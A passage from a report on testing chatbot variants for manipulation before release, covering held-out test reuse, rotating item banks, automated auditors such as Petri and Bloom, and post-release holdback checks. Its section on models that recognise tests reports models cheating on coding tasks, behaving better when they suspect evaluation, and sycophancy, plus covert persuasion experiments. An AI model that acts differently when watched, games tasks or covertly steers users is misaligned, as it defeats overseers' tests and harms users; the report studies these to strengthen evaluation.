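| Adaptive, at most five fails | 0.10 | 4,400 |
| Adaptive, any number of fails | 0.19 | 14,600 |

The exact binomial sum is again the better way to set the pass mark. With a limit of 10% and the same three values of T, a variant passes with at most 69 manipulative replies in 1,000 if the list is fixed, 47 if the set is retired at the fifth fail, and 10 if there is no cap on fails. A sound variant with a true rate of 3% averages 30 such replies, so it would nearly always pass with the cap and almost never without it.

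The drawback of the cap is that the company needs new items sooner. At a failure rate of 23%, the fifth fail comes after about 22 variants, not 100. Heavily reused tests have also often stayed more reliable than these worst-case figures suggest.

A company can also keep T small by limiting what engineers may build. If every variant is the current prompt plus some subset of ten optional sentences, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 variants exist. The bound is then 0.07 no matter how many queries the engineers make or how detailed the answers are, provided nobody wrote the ten sentences after seeing the held-out results.

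More detailed answers loosen the bound substantially when the engineers can write anything. If the holder reports a separate pass or fail for each of seven kinds of situation, each query has 128 possible answers instead of two. With 1,000 items of each kind, the bound after 100 adaptive queries is about 0.49, which is too loose to be useful.

In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) studied this problem for language-model benchmarks that report several criteria. They proved that if users may weight the criteria as they like, the number of items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, up to the order of √k for k submissions.

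Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four public benchmarks. Their attacker built thousands of "routers", each of which sent every prompt to one of two models at random, and then combined the routers that got better feedback. On average, the combined router came first on the reused items but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials with feedback by task, and in 49% with a single overall score. The attack took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, whoever holds the test items can easily avoid it by giving one verdict per variant.

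### The Ladder

To limit what competitors learn, the organiser in *The Ladder* chooses a step size η and does the following for each submission.

1. Compute the submission's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published rate by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

A competitor gets the same answer whether a submission is slightly better or much worse than the record, so competitors learn nothing from small accidental gains. Error rates lie between 0 and 1, so the record can improve only about 1/η times. That limits the number of possible histories, and the proof then applies the counting argument above. With high probability, the published best stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best after k submissions, even if competitors try to exploit the feedback.

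The theorem's constants are large, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 for 100 submissions at 95% confidence takes about 280,000 items, even at the best step size. With 1,000 items, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at most about 0.33.

The method does much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Its inventors, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt, ran the random-guess attack against 4,000 hidden labels. The usual contest scoring became badly misleading, while their method showed only the small bias expected from picking the best of many random lists. They used a version that needs no step size and publishes a score only if it improves on the record by more than one standard error. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest, and the top ten changed by only a few places.

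The guarantee weakens when one competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A company whose five teams submit variants to one held-out set should therefore give them a shared query budget.

The Ladder suits a contest better than a release gate. It tracks the best score so far, but a gate only has to check whether each variant is under the limit. Showing engineers the best score would also encourage them to try to beat it.

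### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a method called Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. It fits product testing more naturally because it compares the held-out set with data the analyst can already see, which in a company would be the working set. The holder chooses a threshold and a budget, say 4 percentage points and five warnings, and the method then works as follows.

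1. An engineer submits a variant, and the software measures its rate of manipulation on both sets.
2. If the two rates differ by less than the threshold, the software returns the rate from the working set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate with a little random noise added, and the budget falls by one.
4. When the budget runs out, the software stops answering.

If a variant scores 3% on the working set and 4% on the held-out set, the software reports 3%, which the engineer already knew. If it scores 3% and 11%, the software reports a figure near 11% and uses up one of its limited number of warnings. The software also adds noise to the threshold so that no single held-out item has much influence on any answer. This property, called differential privacy, was developed to protect people's records in databases, and it also prevents an analyst from fitting a variant to particular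 items.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen distance of the true rate. The number of queries can be very large, as long as few of them reveal a gap between the sets. But the required sample sizes are impractically large for a manipulation test. With 100 queries, a budget of five and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 6.9 million held-out items to guarantee an error of at most 0.10.

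Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and stops after a set number of failures. Its proof uses essentially the same count as the table's cap of five fails, for which 1,000 items were enough for an error of about 0.10. For a manipulation test of typical size, reporting only pass or fail and capping the number of fails therefore gives a far better guarantee than either of the cleverer methods.

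### Trials with language models

Bertran and colleagues tested whether such sparse feedback would stop engineers from making progress, using agents built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The agents developed models for eight tasks, including language modelling and judging the quality of chatbot replies. After each attempt, the agent found out only whether it had beaten its previous best. On all eight tasks, the results on unseen data were as good as when the agents saw exact scores, or slightly better.

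The researchers capped each run at 50 attempts and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, the counting argument limits the error to 2.4 percentage points for the first model in the series and 4.7 for the seventh. They checked a tighter version of the bound on five tasks, where the actual gaps between validation and unseen data were at most 1.9 points.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, built a method called REUSE for loops in which a language model keeps proposing changes to a system. The loop learns only which change the method accepted, if any. REUSE divides its error allowance over every possible history of decisions. With one candidate per round and an overall allowance of 5%, the share for round t after p accepted changes is

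0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)].

In round 10, after two accepted changes, that is about one in a million. A company could use the same formula to decide whether each new variant manipulates less than the current product, but it would soon need very strong evidence to accept a change.

In the trial, a small language model worked to improve a program that predicts forest cover types, over 200 rounds of up to eight candidates each. In 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, a loop that always took the best-scoring change accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, nearly a fifth of the total. REUSE accepted no such changes and ended with almost the same accuracy.

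REUSE accepted no false improvements, but this is weaker support for the method than it seems, because an ordinary Bonferroni correction accepted none either. Bonferroni made much less progress than REUSE, which is odd because, with eight candidates, REUSE's formula is stricter after the first accepted change. The difference may come from how the loop chose its candidates.

These trials all scored accuracy or a similar measure of skill, so their results, like those of the image contests, may not apply to a team that is also trying to increase engagement.

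### Secrecy and scrutiny

Hidden sets are common in public testing. The photo-rating contest had 12,000 test photographs, of which 3,600 determined the public ranking and 8,400 the final one. *AILuminate* (2025), a chatbot safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has practice prompts for developers and hidden prompts for the official test.

The obvious objection to a held-out set is that people can't criticise a test they can't see. A team whose variant failed can't find out whether some items were badly written or the judge counted ordinary warmth as manipulation. Outsiders know even less. If a company announces that a product passed its own hidden test, they can't tell whether the test was demanding or easy, or whether there was a test at all.

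Practice items partly address this. If the company draws the practice and hidden items at random from one pool and publishes the practice half with the scoring rule and pass mark, critics can judge what the test covers and how well it is written, while the hidden items stay secret. Engineers can also use the practice half to see what the test leaves out, which makes its blind spots easier to exploit. Publishing still seems worth it, because a company's own engineers will usually discover the gaps anyway, while outsiders have no other way to learn of them.

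A company can show that it didn't change the hidden items after seeing the results by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file before testing starts. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and even a tiny edit produces a different one. When the company retires the items and publishes them, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the first one. A match shows that the items are unchanged, but not that the company ran the test honestly or reported the right result.

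An independent reviewer has to read the items and the sealed record under a confidentiality agreement, and ideally run the test. When a team appeals a failure, the same reviewer can examine the replies that the judge flagged and rule on them without telling the team what the items were. If the reviewer overturns a verdict because the judge was wrong, the correction has to apply to every variant tested on that set, including those that passed. Otherwise only the failures would be rechecked, and appeals would become another way of retesting until something passes.

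## Rotating and adaptive tests

A held-out set becomes less reliable with repeated use, so a company needs new items. A rotating set provides them on a schedule, either by redrawing from a large bank or by replacing old items. In an adaptive test, a person or program writes or chooses items in response to the variant being tested.

### Drawing from an item bank

Suppose the invented company writes a bank of 5,000 items and draws 300 at random for each release. Every variant in a batch gets the same 300, and the company makes the draw only after the engineers have submitted the batch. Each item has a 6% chance of selection per release, so the share of the bank that the company has used after ten releases is about

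1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.46.

Rotation still helps when nearly half the bank has been used. For example, engineers might see the failed replies to every used item and rewrite a prompt until the variant manipulates on only 2% of used items but still on 12% of unused ones. On a fixed test, the variant would manipulate on about 2% of items and pass almost every time. On the eleventh draw, it would average 0.46 × 2% + 0.54 × 12%, or 7.4%, and have about a 4% chance of passing with the earlier example's pass mark of 14 failures in 300.

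The company has to retire items and write new ones to stop the used share from growing. Retiring each item after one use keeps the whole bank fresh but requires 300 new items per release. Retiring items after their second use cuts that to about 150, though in the long run half the bank will have been used once. But a mixed draw lets the company compare each variant's rate on used and unused items without running anything extra.

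New items do not necessarily distinguish variants better than old ones. The analysis of 60 benchmarks that Ulurmak and Kurban cite also found that 54.5% of those more than five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This small gap suggests that age is only part of the problem. Ulurmak and Kurban also mention LiveBench, which draws its questions from recent sources and scores the answers objectively. A company could base its items on recent kinds of conversation, but manipulation has no answer key, so the results of each new batch would also depend on the judge. If the same people write every batch from the same list of tactics, the test will keep missing the same kinds of manipulation.

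### Keeping scores comparable

When the items change, a variant may score lower because it manipulates less or because the new items are less likely to provoke manipulation. Exam boards have the same problem every year, and one solution is to include anchor items, which appear in both the old and new tests.

Suppose the company's March release manipulates on 10% of the anchors. In June, a new variant also manipulates on 10% of the anchors but only 5% of the new items. The two variants seem equally manipulative, and the new items seem easier.

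Item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised exams, puts variants and items on one scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a variant manipulates on an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))),

where θ is the variant's tendency to manipulate and b is how mild the item is. If we treat all the old items as having b = 0, a rate of 10% gives θ = ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20. A rate of 5% on the new items means that θ − b = −2.94, so b is about 0.75. If another variant then scores 3% on the new items, its θ is −3.48 + 0.75 = −2.73, which corresponds to about 6% on the old ones. In practice the software estimates b separately for every item, using the results of many variants.

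Ignoring the change would be disastrous for the gate. A variant at the 10% limit passes the 300-item test 0.06% of the time, but if the new items halve its measured rate to 5%, it passes about 46% of the time. Nobody is likely to complain, because more variants are passing. (Harder items cause the opposite error, and engineers will report that one quickly.)

Lowering the pass mark only partly fixes this. To bring the chance of a false pass back below 0.1%, the company could allow at most 4 failures. A sound variant that manipulates on 3% of the old items would then pass only about 56% of the time, down from 96%. Mild items also provide less information, so the company needs more of them.

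Anchors give an imprecise estimate of any single variant's rate. With 100 anchors and a true rate of 10%, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the company should estimate the change in difficulty from the whole batch of variants. Engineers have also had more chances to learn the anchors than any other items. If they have rewritten prompts to suit the anchors, variants will do better on the anchors than on new items, and the company will wrongly conclude that the new items are harder and relax the pass mark.

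An AI company can also run frozen old variants on the new test, as in the earlier comparison of used and fresh items. This is usually better than relying on anchors alone, because the old variants cannot have learned the new items. Each kind of manipulation should also have its own scale, because the model represents only one underlying tendency, θ. A single θ could not describe Claude 3 Opus's very different *DarkBench* scores for sycophancy and user retention.

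Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) gives an example of a refresh that made some items easier. Petri is an open-source tool in which one language model tests another in conversation, starting from written scenarios called seeds. For the January 2026 version, Anthropic revised the existing seeds to make them more realistic and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. It ran the original and revised seeds on the same ten models, the comparison with unchanged variants described above.

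Rates of misbehaviour stayed broadly similar for most of the ten models, but several took drastic action on their own initiative less often, especially when Anthropic also filtered out unrealistic messages. After reading the transcripts, Anthropic's staff concluded that some models had probably missed the temptation because the revised scenarios placed it later and surrounded it with mundane material. Someone who compared a new model's score on the revised seeds with an old model's score on the original ones could have mistaken the drop for progress in safety.

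### Human testers and automated auditors

The oldest adaptive test is to have a person talk to the variant and follow up on anything that seems wrong. If a chatbot replies a little coolly when a user mentions a friend, the tester can mention the friend again, cancel a plan, or say that the friend dislikes the app. A stored prompt can't be adapted to the chatbot's replies in this way. But a tester's impression is hard to weigh against an A/B result, as OpenAI found with HH.

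A company can give testers the same time with each finalist and ask them to name the tactic they suspect, which makes their impressions easier to use. Someone else then writes a few hundred new conversations to test for that tactic. The company runs every finalist on these conversations to measure how common the tactic is, and applies the usual pass mark.

Automated auditors use a language model to do the tester's job. In Petri, an auditor plays the user and invents the setting, and a judge scores the transcript. The model under test is called the target. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's documentation, describes a one-paragraph seed about sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. From this seed, the auditor makes up the user, writes the system prompt and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another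 approach. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in qualities, including unprompted sycophancy, and cites particular messages to explain its scores.

Anthropic has used Petri in release assessments of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, in May 2026. Version 3.0, released at the same time, lets users change the auditor and target separately. An add-on called Dish runs the target with its real system prompt and surrounding software, and Petri now works with Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring one chosen behaviour.

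Bloom is closer to what a release gate needs. One model reads a description of the behaviour being tested, works out what to look for and writes scenarios. A model then plays the user in each scenario, and a judge scores the results. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) tested whether their tool, Bloom, could recognise planted behaviour. They gave Claude models ten system prompts, each producing a different quirk, and ran 50 conversations with and without each prompt. Bloom clearly separated the altered model from the original for nine of the ten quirks, including inappropriate emotional bonding. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers read the transcripts and found that the original model promoted itself about as often. But planted behaviour is probably easier to detect than behaviour that results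 from choosing among product variants.

They also compared 11 possible judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, 0.86, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those two models' mistakes. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with only three or four transcripts for each, so a company would need to run its own check of how well a judge scores manipulation.

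None of this measures efficacy. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only when a person's view changes, which a conversation between two models cannot show.

### Testing where the winner gained most

Human testers and automated auditors start from someone's idea of what might go wrong. A company can instead start from the A/B test and ask where the winning variant's extra engagement came from. If manipulation produced the gain, the gain should be concentrated among the users and situations where the manipulation works.

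In the first example of an A/B test, with 20,000 users per group, the new variant brought back 240 more people than the control. Suppose that 1,000 users in each group had mostly used the assistant for late-night personal conversations before the trial, and that 40% of them returned in the control group and 52% with the new variant. These users are 5% of each group but account for 120 of the 240 extra returns. The company would write a few hundred test items about late-night personal conversations and run them on both the new variant and the current product.

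The company should group users by what they did before the trial. If it groups them by what they discussed during the trial, the comparison is no longer random, because a variant that encourages users to share personal matters will bring different people into the "personal conversations" group. Staff can still read conversations from the trial to decide what the test items should contain. To protect users' privacy, they should write new conversations based on the patterns they see, because real messages may identify people even without names.

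Some small groups will also show large gains by luck. If the company divides the users into 40 groups of 500, each group's gain has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, and the largest of 40 chance differences will average nearly 7 points. The simplest remedy is to use half the users to find the groups and the other half to check the gain. A mistake does little harm, though, since the result only decides where to test. The 12-point gap in the example has a standard error of 2.2 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

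This design needs no list of tactics, so it complements the others well. It can still miss manipulation that raises everyone's engagement slightly. A gain concentrated in one group may also have a harmless cause. For example, people who talk late at night may return because the new variant gives better advice. The case for this design is mostly theoretical for now, because published evidence that such tests work on chatbots is hard to find, and a company cannot validate one by exposing users to a variant it knows to be manipulative.

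### The costs of adapting

A variant that is tested for longer will usually look worse. If each hour of testing has a 10% chance of exposing a certain fault, two hours will expose it 19% of the time and ten hours 65%. Testers spend longer on a variant they distrust, which is sensible when looking for faults, but the number of faults found is then a poor guide to which variant is better.

An automated auditor's results also depend on how many turns it gets. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave Petri's auditor 235 turns, spread over several attempts, instead of 30. The worst attempt contained more concerning behaviour on all three models they tested. According to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), OpenAI cautions that its auditing agents' results depend on their access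 and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. A company comparing finalists should therefore fix the auditor, the number of conversations and the number of turns in advance.

Even with equal effort, comparisons are noisier because each variant gets different items. When two variants answer the same items, some of the luck in item choice affects both scores and cancels out. If their scores have a correlation of one-third, as in the earlier example of near-copies, a company using different items for each variant needs 1.5 times as many items for an equally precise comparison. Bloom can reduce this problem by giving every variant the same opening messages, but then it doesn't adapt to each variant.

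The choice of auditor can matter more than either kind of noise. In the Bloom experiments, one quirk made the model steadily more peppy. With Claude Opus 4.1 playing the user, the altered model scored about 6 points higher than the original on a 10-point scale. With GPT-5 playing the user in the same scenarios, the difference was about 1 point.

Using one model to both write and judge the conversations is convenient, but it hides the model's mistakes. Suppose the model doesn't classify "one more thing before you go" as manipulative. As the judge, it won't flag the phrase, and as the auditor, it will rarely set up a farewell likely to elicit it. If a different model wrote the conversations, some would probably contain phrases like it, and a person reading a sample could notice that the judge had missed them. When one model does both jobs, the sample may not contain any such phrases, so the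 person reading it couldn't discover the judge's mistake.

An auditor can also become a fixed test if the model, seeds and judge never change. It may write new sentences every time, but its conversations come from the same limited range. Engineers might learn, for example, that the lonely users it plays always mention their loneliness in the first message. More than 170 of Petri's seeds are public, so model developers can study them. A company should write some private seeds, replace the auditor and judge from time to time, and test the same few unchanged product variants before and after each change.

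### Models that recognise tests

Rotation and adaptation stop engineers from fitting a variant to known items, but the variant can still detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Even when the test conversation is new, a model can detect signs such as a user whose messages are implausibly tidy or a crisis that develops too conveniently.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether conversations came from tests or real use. They used 746 conversations and collected the test ones fresh for each model, so memory of old transcripts could not explain the results. Given one conversation of each kind, a model would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Among the models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each company's newest release did best. Because the researchers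 asked the models directly, the results don't show what the models notice unprompted.

Recognition matters to a release gate only if it changes behaviour. Suppose that a variant manipulates in 12% of replies when it takes a conversation as real and in 2% when it suspects a test, and that it suspects 80% of test conversations. Its measured rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4%.

This variant is over the 10% limit in real use but passes the 300-item test about 78% of the time. Drawing another 300 items gives the same odds, and a test of 3,000 items would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure. If some variants recognise tests more readily than others, those variants will also be more likely to pass.

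Evidence on how evaluation awareness affects behaviour is mixed. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of evaluation awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse, according to the system card passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This suggests that the ordinary tests had made the model look slightly better behaved than it was. Anthropic also allowed that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as careful with real users.

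A stronger example comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a blog post by peralice (2026). In one coding task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When a line at the start of the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which had rates of 57% and 53%. The post describes the work as very tentative, and it covers only one task, but it shows that the problem can appear from one release to the next.

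OpenAI found the opposite pattern when it studied whether six models respected warnings while using its coding tool, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test than in similar real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers matched test and real cases only approximately, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

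A company therefore can't assume that its test understates manipulation and add a fixed margin. It has to find out how its own variants react to being tested. One easy check, used in the blog post, is to run the same items with and without a line announcing a test. If the manipulation rate changes substantially, the variant's behaviour depends on cues that it is being tested. No change is less informative, because the variant may have responded to both runs as tests.

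Companies that can inspect a model's internal activity can also look for signs that test awareness affects its choices. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic found evidence of test awareness influencing a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse, which readers would need to know. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one advanced model because the model so often said it was being tested.

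The other remedy is to make tests more realistic. In the January 2026 version of Petri, revised seeds and a filter for implausible messages together reduced how often Claude models said they were in a test by a median of 47.3%. Because a model may notice a test without saying so, researchers also use a "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a model shown an audit and a real conversation mistakes the audit for the real one. An audit indistinguishable from real use would score 50%.

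Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, raised this figure from 4.6% to 32.8% in one set of coding audits by giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code. These resources did not significantly change how often the model cheated. The approach did not improve audits of ordinary chat, which are more relevant to a chat assistant.

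Some real situations look like tests to a model. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged genuine conversations with vulnerable users less realistic than ordinary coding sessions, and genuine harmful requests less realistic still. A manipulation test has to include vulnerable users, so better writing may never fully disguise it. But a model that mistakes some real users in distress for tests may treat them as it treats users in tests.

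Ahlqvist and colleagues used extra computation instead of real materials. Their auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the target criticises them, and the auditor sends the one that looks most like real use. The realism win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. However, the most realistic message is often one that avoids the subject of the test, so a conversation meant to explore a user's loneliness might drift into recipes. With GPT-5.5 as the critic, only about 9% of the criticisms took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8.

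The realistic audits also exposed different faults. Three of the four models behaved worse overall, while GPT-5.5 behaved better. Both Claude models more often gave in to a sympathetic user who pushed back once, when they should have kept to their original assessment. An exaggerated test might never reveal this kind of sycophancy, which is probably much more common in a chat product than dramatic misbehavior.

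### Combining the tests

Each kind of test addresses a different failure.

| Test | Failure it addresses best | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | A new variant is worse than earlier ones on known tactics | Engineers learn the items, and blind spots persist |
| Held-out | Choosing or rewriting variants has made the working scores too good | Each answer reveals a little, and the items may share the working set's blind spots |
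| Rotating | Items have leaked, or engineers have learned them | New items may be easier, and may cover the same tactics |
| Adaptive | The variant manipulates in ways that nobody wrote an item for | Scores are hard to compare, and the auditor has blind spots of its own |

A variant that recognises tests can defeat all four. A realistic adaptive test probably has the best chance of catching it, but the evidence so far doesn't show that realism alone is enough.

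Suppose the company has 40 variants a month and can afford about 20,000 replies from them. It could spend these as follows.

1. Run all 40 variants on the same new draw of 300 items from the bank, which takes 12,000 replies. Run three frozen variants on the same items for another 900, to check whether the difficulty has changed.
2. After the A/B test, write 300 items about the situations where the winner gained most. Running the winner and the current product on them takes 600 replies.
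3. Give an automated auditor 90 conversations with each of the same two variants. At 30 turns each, this takes 5,400 replies, plus the cost of the auditor and judge.
4. If the winner is still acceptable, run it once on 1,000 held-out items.

The total is 19,900 replies. The three frozen variants stay fixed, so the company can compare one month with the next without keeping the same items. If the auditor finds a new tactic, the company should measure it on fresh items before rejecting the winner, then add similar items to the bank for later releases.

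The easiest way to reduce the number of replies is to run the manipulation test after the other offline tests. If only ten variants pass those, the first step needs 3,000 replies instead of 12,000, and the total falls to 10,900. The pass mark then has to account for only ten tries. After that, the company could audit only the winner or hold fewer conversations. It should cut the second and fourth steps last, since together they use only 1,600 replies and concentrate on the one variant that the company is about to release.

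## Checking the released variant and answering for it

All the tests described so far take place before release. The company should measure the winning variant again afterwards, because the A/B result it was chosen for is probably too high, and because some harm takes longer to appear than an A/B test lasts.

### Why the winner's gain is too high

The variant with the best A/B result out of ten probably owes part of that result to luck. This is the optimizer's curse again, usually called the winner's curse in research on A/B tests. With 20,000 users per group, each variant's return rate has a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. If all ten finalists were equally good, the winner's measured rate would be too high by an average of 1.54 standard errors, or about 0.5 percentage points.

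The errors add up when a company totals its gains at the end of the year. An experiment with a true gain of a, a standard error of s and a launch threshold of c adds an average error of

s × φ((c − a)/s),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, s is 0.5 points, and the threshold is 1.96 standard errors. Each experiment adds 0.5 × 0.058, or 0.029 points. The company would launch two or three of the changes and report a total gain of about 2.9 points, all of it luck. Minyong Lee and Milan Shen studied this kind of error in 2018. According to *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, they examined how totals that include only significant experiments come out too high, and proposed estimators that correct for it.

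For a single winner, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed several corrections. One allows for the fact that the company would not be looking at this variant if the runner-up had beaten it. Say the winner's return rate is 41.2%, the runner-up's is 41.0% and the control group's is 40.0%. The corrected estimate is the true rate μ at which, of all the results that would beat 41.0%, half would be above 41.2%:

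Q((41.2 − μ)/0.35) = ½ × Q((41.0 − μ)/0.35).

The solution is about 40.9%, so the estimated gain over the control falls from 1.2 points to 0.9.

The correction becomes erratic when the top two variants have similar scores. If the runner-up had scored 41.15%, the winner's corrected rate would be about 39.6%, worse than the control. Andrews and colleagues also offer a hybrid method that limits the width of the confidence interval near ties. In simulations, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026, *Valuing Winners*) found that the hybrid method's intervals were wider than necessary.

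Berman and colleagues also found that no method is best for every purpose. To decide which variant to release, a company can use the raw results. To predict how well the winner will do, it can also use the raw results if the variants differ a lot. If they are nearly equal, cross-fitting works better. In cross-fitting, the company chooses a winner using half of the users, measures it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two measurements. Corrections also make estimates noisier, so a company may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats a well-tuned current product.

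An inflated gain can distort decisions about manipulation too. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about HH against a good A/B result. When a variant is the best of several candidates, its A/B result tends to overstate the case for release. Staff who investigate unusually large gains will also spend time on variants that scored well by chance, unless they use corrected figures.

### Holdback groups and surveys

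A simpler remedy, for a company that can wait, is to measure the winner on data it didn't use to choose the winner. To do this, it can keep a random sample of users, called a holdback group, on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. If the invented company has 3 million users and holds back 2% of them, the group has 60,000 people, and the standard error of the difference in return rates is about 0.2 points.

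The timing of any decline helps to explain it. If the gain was 1.2 points in the A/B test but 0.7 in the first week after release, and stays there, the extra half-point in the test was probably luck. If the gain starts at 1.2 points and is gone by the eighth week, the novelty may have worn off, or users may have come to resent something the variant does. The company has to include in the comparison everyone it originally assigned, and count those who have left as not returning. Otherwise a variant that drives people away could look good because only those who stay are counted.

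A lasting gain could still come from dependence, so the company also needs to track other outcomes. These might include cancellations, messages sent after a goodbye, and the hours the heaviest 1% of users spend with the assistant.

Rare harms are harder to detect. Suppose 1 user in 10,000 has a serious crisis on the old version and 2 in 10,000 do on the new one. The company would expect 6 cases in the holdback group, compared with 12 at the new version's rate. A test at the 5% level would detect this doubling only about 60% of the time, even if the company heard about every case.

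A holdback group can also mislead if the old version has the same fault. GG was already sycophantic, so a comparison with users kept on GG would have understated HH's harm. Keeping one group on the same version through several releases would reveal small harms that add up, but its members would miss the improvements, and the company should never withhold a safety fix from them.

Surveys can measure some of what behaviour doesn't show. The company might ask people in both groups whether they regret the time they spent with the assistant last week, or whether they put off talking to a friend because the assistant was available. The holdback group provides a baseline, since people regret some of the time they spend on almost any product. If 2,000 people in each group answer, and 20% of the holdback group and 23% of the other group report regret, the 3-point difference has a standard error of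 1.3 points. But people who have quit are less likely to answer, so the survey may miss the angriest users.

Regret surveys can also miss influence that people don't notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, some with help from a chatbot that promoted sponsored titles. They could then keep the book or take $1 instead. The chatbot changed which books people chose, but it did not significantly reduce how often they kept them, and few people noticed the steering. The sponsored books may have been just as good, leaving little to regret, but people may also tend to value whatever they end up with. So a low rate of regret is weak evidence that a variant is harmless.

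### An eight-week experiment

A November 2026 field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), measured covert influence over a much longer period than most A/B tests cover. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation openly meant to persuade them.

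Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about policy, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044, so the covert effect is hard to distinguish from zero but very unlikely to be anywhere near 0.36. Adjusting for people's earlier views would make the comparison more precise.

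Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) had already argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that AI is highly persuasive in studies but that there is no evidence of this in real use. The field experiment is stronger evidence than a lack of known cases, since successful covert persuasion might never be discovered.

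The experiment implies that a short test that assigns people to discuss a sensitive subject with a persuasive model, as the DeepMind study did, probably overstates the model's effect in ordinary use, where the subject may rarely come up. To estimate that effect, the company has to account for how often users discuss the subject with the model.

The second implication is that a typical A/B test could easily miss a covert effect of this kind. If the effect was real and built up evenly, two weeks would have produced a shift of only 0.0085 standard deviations. A company would need about 217,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, compared with about 14,000 for the full eight weeks. If the variant pushed all its users the same way, a shift of one percentage point among 3 million users would still be 30,000 people.

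Some effects also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained after a month. If Kalla's 0.36 faded at the same rate, 0.13 to 0.15 would be left, which is still about four times the covert effect.

These results provide little evidence about the manipulation that engagement metrics are most likely to favour. The covert chatbot had to wait for an economic policy to come up, whereas a companion app has a chance to make the user feel guilty about leaving every time a conversation ends. The experiment measured political attitudes, and people may respond differently when the issue is loneliness or money. According to Tadepalli, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI got people to give more real money to charity than expert human persuaders did, but researchers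 had assigned those conversations too.

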